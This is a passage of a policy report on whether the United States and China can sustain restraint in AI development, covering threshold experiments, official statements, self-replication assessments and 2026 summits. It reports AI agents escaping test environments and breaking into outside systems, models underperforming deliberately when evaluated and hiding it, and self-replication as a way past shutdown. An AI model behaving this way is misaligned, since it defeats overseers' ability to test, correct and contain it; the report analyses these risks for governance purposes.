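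A warning might also reveal that the danger is closer than anyone thought. Hurlstone, White and Newell tested this case in *Sensitivity of collective action to early-warning signals of shifting climate tipping points*, with 750 people playing online in groups of five. Each person had 40 tokens, and a closer danger meant the group had to give more to avoid it. Some groups began knowing only that the threshold was between 50 and 150 tokens, then learned halfway through that it was actually between 135 and 165, or between 145 and 155.

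Both warnings increased contributions, but only 28 percent of groups reached 150 tokens after the less precise warning and 36 percent after the more precise one. Of the groups that had faced a range of 100 to 200 from the start, a similar share, 28 percent, reached 150. The warnings came late. By halfway, a group on course for 100 tokens would have given 50, and could reach 150 only if every member gave the maximum in every remaining round.

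Even groups that knew the threshold from the start sometimes failed. All of those with a threshold of 100 reached it, but only 64 percent of those with a threshold of 150 did. The higher threshold required more trust. A member who gave an equal share of the 150 tokens would keep 10 tokens if the group succeeded and 1 if it failed. A member who gave nothing and caused the group to fail would keep 4. If we treat the game as a single choice, giving an equal share is worthwhile only if the chance that the others will do the same is more than one in three. With a threshold of 100, the chance only has to be more than one in nine.

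AI developers could face the same problem. If tests showed that the danger threshold was closer than expected, restraint would become more urgent, but both countries would also have to give up more of the progress they had hoped for.

### From ten students to two AI powers

All the players in a group received the same information about the threshold, so these experiments test shared uncertainty, not disagreement. We can use the chip formula to estimate how disagreement might affect contributions. A student who believed the threshold was between 145 and 155 would value an expensive chip at €1.55 if the group's total was within that range. A student who believed it was between 100 and 200 would value the same chip at €0.20 and would not buy it.

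The experiments also involved more players than a race between two powers and offered no prize for getting ahead. The next table adjusts the poker-chip game for these differences. Each player can still give 20 chips, so with two players the uncertain range shrinks from 100–200 to 20–40. The prize is an extra €1 for each expensive chip a player withholds. The last column shows how large the loss must be for complete restraint to be stable.

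| Version of the game | Loss needed |
|---|---|
| Ten players | €95 |
| Two players | €19 |
| Two players, with a prize for giving less | €39 |
| Two players, where only the smaller contribution counts | €10 |
| Two players, where only the smaller contribution counts, with a prize for giving less | €20 |

Having only two players favours caution because each controls more of the total risk. But the number of players makes no difference by itself in the chip formula, so if the range stayed 100 chips wide, two players would need the same €95 loss as ten.

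A prize for getting ahead roughly doubles the loss from disaster needed to sustain restraint. If the benefits of leading in AI are large compared with the harm of a disaster, restraint could fail even when both governments know the threshold fairly precisely.

The last two rows are closer to Fudenberg and Koh's model, in which the danger depends only on the most advanced system. Each state then has more reason to do its part if it trusts the other, because neither can make up for the other's shortfall. In the Vienna experiment, groups of ten almost never succeeded when the threshold was uncertain and only the smallest contribution counted. Each of two rivals has to trust only one other party instead of nine, but if that trust is misplaced, doing its own part won't be enough.

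The size of the loss probably favours caution most. In the poker-chip game, a disaster cost each student €15, not much more than the €11 price of giving every chip. Losing control of AI could harm a country far more than slower progress would. We therefore can't use the dividing line of 15.8 chips to judge how precisely governments need to know the danger threshold. If the loss were €1,500, restraint among ten players would be stable with a range of almost 1,600 chips for the possible threshold, provided they had enough chips to cover it. In a race like Tan's, however, a loss that large would not change the outcome.

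When fear of crossing the threshold is not enough to sustain cooperation, Barrett and Dannenberg recommend trade restrictions like those in the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer. With a threshold range of 100 chips, a penalty of €0.80 for each expensive chip withheld would cover the difference between the chip's price and its return. AI powers would find such penalties harder to use, because they can't measure each other's restraint as easily as experimenters can count chips.

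## On which of the three do the United States and China differ?

In laboratory experiments, researchers know what each player has heard about the threshold because they supply the information. Researchers studying what the American and Chinese governments believe about AI have only speeches, policy documents and press reports. These show which dangers each government is planning for, but give much less evidence of how close it thinks those dangers are. Public statements are also only a rough guide to a government's beliefs, because officials may exaggerate or hide their fears to gain an advantage.

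### China's written warnings

Chinese regulators have warned about loss of control in three successive editions of a national AI safety framework. According to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), the first edition, from September 2024, said only that it could not be ruled out that a future AI would obtain outside resources, copy itself, become self-aware and compete with humans for control. Version 2.0, released a year later, added that AI might first make a sudden and unexpectedly large leap in intelligence. It also made preventing loss of control a principle of governance, and an expert commentary on the regulator's website linked this principle to human survival.

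The *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), drafted by the standards committee TC260, came out on 14 September 2026 at the opening of China's cybersecurity week (China Daily, *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary*, 2026). Its preface describes an already visible, self-accelerating trend of models optimizing and improving themselves. TC260 leaves open whether this progress will outrun people's ability to predict and control it.

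These passages list abilities that would make an AI dangerous, but they don't specify a level of capability at which people would be likely to lose control. Version 2.0 introduced principles for grading risks, according to SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*. In version 3.0, the grade depends on how intelligent a system is, where people use it and how widely. A less intelligent system that ran a power grid could therefore rank as a greater risk than a more intelligent one in a laboratory.

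Chinese officials also use "loss of control" for problems of very different sizes. In May 2026, the cyberspace regulator issued guidelines for AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision. The Straits Times reports that the guidelines list "operational loss of control" alongside software vulnerabilities and corrupted data. An agent that ignored a stop command might be out of control in this sense without threatening anyone's survival. So a Chinese official could think that today's systems have passed the threshold for small failures but are still far from the one for a catastrophe.

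The most explicit Chinese attempt to draw lines comes from outside the government. In July 2025, Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute, and Concordia AI, a Beijing organization that works on AI safety, published a *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*. Its yellow lines give early warning that a model needs stronger safeguards. Its red lines mark risks that developers should not accept, and developers should suspend the development or use of a model that crosses one. A red line is close to what this report calls a danger threshold. The yellow lines are useful only if progress is gradual, because the kind of leap described in version 2.0 could carry a model past both lines between one test and the next. The lines do not bind the Chinese government, and the national framework does not adopt them as policy.

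### American statements

The United States once had an official threshold, based on computing power rather than capability. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI required companies to tell the government about models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The threshold determined who had to report, not the point where people would lose control. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

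The Trump administration's *America's AI Action Plan*, published in July 2025, acknowledges that people poorly understand how the most advanced AI systems work and often cannot explain their outputs. It calls for research on controlling these systems and for tests of national security risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. It does not name a capability level at which development should slow.

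Trump has repeatedly dismissed fears that AI could threaten humanity, according to *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026). He thinks a smart president is all it takes to rein in AI, according to a New York Times headline cited by Rendall and colleagues.

A threshold is hard to infer from remarks like these. A leader who thinks a disaster is very unlikely might believe that the danger point is far away, that existing systems are weaker than they look, or that experts' reassuring estimates are unlikely to be far wrong. The remark about a smart president fits the first explanation best, because it concerns how easily people can keep control. But a leader could also take the danger seriously and care more about winning. Trump has written "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" and argues that regulation could let China overtake the United States.

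Other members of his administration sound more concerned. In remarks quoted in *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two countries should guard against shared risks and keep human judgement "firmly in command of this technology".

China's government has described loss of control in more detail in its public documents than the current American government has. This does not show that China puts the threshold lower, because governments routinely plan for disasters they think are unlikely. CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) reports that Chinese policymakers largely see AI as powerful but governable, while the American debate focuses on whether AI could threaten humanity. The public record shows that both governments know about the danger, but it contains too little evidence to establish which of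 them thinks the danger begins earlier.

### Who is ahead, and whose systems are dangerous

Both sides are more forthcoming about position. In September 2026, Trump wrote, "We are leading China, and all others," as quoted in ABC News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026). In November, Bessent said that China was probably "many years behind" in its efforts to make its own chips, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). A country that far behind in chips can still be only months behind in models.

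Eric Xu, Huawei's rotating chairman, also thinks China is behind. Thorbecke (2026), in *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?*, quotes him as wondering whether Chinese AI is advanced enough to face the kind of risk that worries American companies. He said Chinese developers "may need to speed up their pace" before they can feel those risks too, though he acknowledged the need for balance.

Xu's argument, which is almost entirely about position, shows how two countries can agree on everything and still have different levels of fear. Suppose both put the danger threshold at 100, the best American systems at 95 and the best Chinese systems at 80, with a standard deviation of 10 on the margin between a system and the threshold. Both would then see a 31 percent chance that the American systems were past the threshold and a 2 percent chance that the Chinese ones were. American developers would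 have reason to slow down at once, while Chinese developers could believe every American warning and still see room to accelerate.

Xu speaks for a company, and recent incidents make his reassurance look weaker. In July 2026, OpenAI agents escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a website that hosts AI models. In August, the Chinese model Kimi K3 got round restrictions in a test environment built by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI. The Straits Times treats the second incident as a sign that Chinese models can evade controls much as American ones do. Neither incident was a catastrophe, but they suggest that the two countries' systems may differ less in this kind of behaviour than in overall capability.

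Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab has argued that China is further along in building AI that improves itself than many people in the West realize. Thorbecke explains that they miss this progress partly because Chinese researchers use different terms for it. An American analyst who searched Chinese papers for a literal translation of the usual English phrase might underestimate China's position.

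American and Chinese officials each describe the other country's systems as a threat. China's minister of state security, Chen Yixin, wrote in September that American models such as Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber could seriously endanger China's critical infrastructure. Bessent has said that people are using "dangerous" Chinese models in cyberattacks, and that an American lead is the best defence.

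Most of these complaints are about what people might do with a rival's AI, not about AI that nobody could control. Fear that a rival will use an obedient model for a cyberattack gives a government a reason to build stronger AI of its own. Only fear of a model that nobody can control supports shared-fate restraint. Analysts who count every warning about foreign AI as evidence of a common fear will therefore overestimate how much the two countries agree.

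Each government also has to guess where its rival is heading. In 2024, a commission that advises the US Congress on China recommended a programme on the scale of the Manhattan Project to develop artificial general intelligence first. Rendall and colleagues argue that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence. If they are right, an American government that assumed China was determined to race would overestimate its future position, even if it measured existing Chinese models correctly.

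### Certainty and doubt

Neither government has published a range for the threshold or a probability of losing control, so the only public evidence of their confidence is how officials phrase things. China's framework is cautiously worded. TC260 wrote in 2024 that it could not rule out an AI that competed with humans for control, and in 2026 that the question called for vigilance. It also cites industry reports that some models deliberately did worse when they detected that they were being evaluated, and concealed it. If models can do this, a low test score is weaker evidence that a system is far from the threshold.

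Trump sounds much surer that AI is manageable, but his administration's written plan says that people often can't explain what advanced models do. The president and his officials differ in tone about as much as the plan and China's framework do. A president's remarks are also a poor guide to his confidence, because a leader who wants companies to invest has a reason to sound certain.

Experts disagree within both countries. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a worldwide slowdown in frontier AI development, and a researcher left the company warning that the makers of AI believe it could "kill us all" within a decade. In China, a paper co-written by the founder of DeepSeek describes AI agents' behaviour as "untrustworthy", while Xu doubts that Chinese models are advanced enough to pose the risks that worry Americans. These examples don't show how many experts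 hold each view, or whether Chinese experts are more or less divided than American ones.

Distrust also affects how each side hears the other's experts. Amodei combined the call for a slowdown with support for American limits on selling advanced chips to China. China's foreign ministry responded by condemning "fearmongering", and the state-run Global Times called his plan a "Cold War playbook". Lian Jye Su, an analyst at the research group Omdia, told The News International (*Does China agree with US AI safety fears?*, 2026) that China was "definitely not receptive" to a pause shaped by American firms. A Chinese official could reject Amodei's plan for these reasons and still privately agree with him about where the danger begins.

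### A red line for self-replication

One technical dispute is specific enough to sort into threshold, position and confidence. Many researchers consider self-replication a warning sign of loss of control, because an AI that could copy itself to other computers would be much harder to switch off. In December 2024, a team at Fudan University in Shanghai published *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line*. The paper reported that two models, one from the American company Meta and one from the Chinese company Alibaba, had already crossed that line.

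The UK AI Security Institute was more reserved in *RepliBench*, published in April 2025. It concluded that the five advanced models it tested did not yet pose a credible threat of self-replication, although they could do many of the necessary tasks and were improving quickly. Shanghai AI Laboratory applied its own yellow and red lines in a July 2025 technical report and reached a third conclusion.

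| Assessment | What would count as crossing the line | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Fudan University | Making a live, separate copy without human help | Two models had crossed it |
| UK AI Security Institute | Posing a credible threat of spreading and surviving outside human control | No model had crossed it, but some might soon |
| Shanghai AI Laboratory | Reaching a yellow line (early warning) or a red line (unacceptable risk) | Most models were below the yellow line, some reasoning models were past it, and none had crossed the red line |

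The Fudan and British teams differed mainly on the threshold. The Fudan team counted a successful copy as enough to cross it. The British researchers also wanted to know whether a model could obtain money and computing power, get past identity checks and keep its copies running. On the capability scale used earlier, the Fudan threshold might be at 80 and the British one at 100, so two teams that both put the best models at 90 would reach opposite verdicts. Repeating the Fudan experiment would not settle the disagreement, because the British researchers could accept its result and still ask what the copy would do next.

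Measurement probably explains less of the difference, though it's hard to be sure because the two teams tested different models. Their findings are broadly compatible, since the British researchers also found that models could copy their own files out of lightly protected systems. The Fudan team did disagree with OpenAI and Google about measurement, contrasting its result with the companies' reports, which had given their own leading models the lowest risk rating for self-replication.

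Confidence accounts for a small part of the difference. The Fudan paper's title states as fact that the threshold has been crossed, whereas the British researchers limited their verdict to current models and expected the missing abilities to appear soon. Someone who read only the two papers' headlines would see a much sharper conflict than the findings support.

The case is weak evidence that the United States and China differ, because the more reserved verdict came from Britain and the two Chinese institutions disagreed. If the Chinese government relied on these teams for advice, it could receive conflicting warnings from two institutions in the same city.

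### The Washington summit

Trump and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, discussed AI in Washington during Xi's state visit of 23 to 25 September 2026. According to Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), they agreed to establish a channel for communicating about AI incidents and a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, with the next exchange in November. Both governments confirmed the channel.

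The White House calls the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026), while the Chinese list of outcomes refers only to AI. The White House also said that the leaders had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence" (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026). Hendrycks and colleagues reserve the term for AI far beyond human ability, but the Trump administration uses it for AI in general. A promise about "super intelligence" could therefore apply to AI that nobody has built or to the chatbots people already use.

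The dialogue could help each side judge the other's position. Bessent expects the two countries to exchange good practices for testing advanced models before release. Using the same tests would make their results easier to compare, but sharing methods alone would not show either government how its rival's unreleased models perform. Comparing tests of whether people can correct or stop a model might also narrow disagreement about the threshold. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* lists the assessment of loss-of-control risk as a topic that still needs research.

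The incident channel could affect beliefs about the threshold more directly, since a system that escaped its operators would be evidence of where control fails. But a government would learn little from a lack of reports. Suppose it sees a 20 percent chance that its rival's systems are near the threshold. It expects a 50 percent chance of a serious incident within a year if they are, and 5 percent if they are not. It also expects its rival to report only 40 percent of such incidents. One report would raise its estimate to 71 percent. A year without a report would lower it only to 17 percent, or to 12 percent if it trusted its rival to report every incident.

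Each government has reasons to keep quiet about an escape. Reporting one would reveal that the country has a system capable of escaping, which may be more advanced than its rival had realized. The report could also damage the company responsible or encourage the rival to demand limits.

So far, the channel also lacks clear rules. Yang (2026), in *US, China should treat AI risk like a pathogen, not a missile*, describes it as little more than an open line between Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng, without a standing group of technical experts. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) points out that public statements do not explain who would staff it or what would happen after an alert. Thorbecke recalls that China declined a Pentagon call on a crisis line in 2023, after a Chinese balloon flew over the United States. Thorbecke would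 like companies and researchers to exchange information directly as well.

Governments already get some of this information from public reporting. TC260's latest framework mentions industry reports of models that broke out of isolation and into real outside systems to improve their test scores, which closely resembles the OpenAI incident at Hugging Face. The channel would add most if governments used it to share incidents that companies had kept secret.

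### Shenzhen and "human control"

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi called for AI to remain under human control, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). They still agreed on "minimum guardrails". Trump said they discussed superintelligence with great interest but did not go into a definition, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026).

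The next day, Bessent said that the leaders had also agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that involve AI, and that AI should not launch major operations by itself. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that neither side has explained how this will work. The agreement extends one from November 2024, when Xi and President Biden said that humans should decide whether to use nuclear weapons.

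The military agreement is about which decisions people hand over to machines, however capable those machines are. A fairly simple program could start a war if a government connected it to missiles, and a far more capable system could escape from a civilian laboratory even if every general followed the agreement. The agreement could reduce the danger of an accidental war without changing either government's estimate of the threshold, its rival's position or its own confidence.

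A broader promise to keep AI under human control does not settle the threshold either. In the earlier example, State A puts the danger threshold at 80, State B puts it at 100, and a race would take the leading systems to 90. Both could sincerely make the promise, but State A would think that it ruled out the race, while State B would think that it could race and keep its word. If State B then went ahead, State A would think that State B had broken its promise.

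The two governments might also disagree about what counts as loss of control. Apollo Research, which studies the risks of advanced AI, compared existing definitions and proposed three degrees: deviation, bounded loss of control and strict loss of control. A government that worried only about the strict kind could tolerate systems that another government already considered out of control.

The promise may still help create common knowledge of the danger. Samm Sacks, a China specialist at Johns Hopkins University, told ABC News before the Washington summit that a formal agreement might be nearly impossible, but that the leaders could "create political space" by acknowledging that AI endangers both countries. Xi's repeated statements about human control partly provide that acknowledgement. Trump's opposition to regulation undermines it, because Chinese officials can't tell whether he doubts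 the danger or expects the United States to win.

Three days before the leaders met and talked about shared risks, the US Commerce Department further restricted Chinese access to advanced chips, including chips in data centres abroad. The restrictions are meant to hold China back, which would change its actual position but not correct either side's estimates. They could make those estimates less accurate if Chinese developers responded by hiding where they train their models.

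Trump and Xi are due to meet for the fourth time this year in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami. The incident channel would be a practical place for the two governments to start finding out whether they agree about the threshold, because making it work will require them to decide which incidents are serious enough to report. They could do this without agreeing on a number, by listing behaviour such as an AI copying itself to outside computers or disabling a shutdown command. Any item that one side wanted to list and the other refused would show where they disagree.
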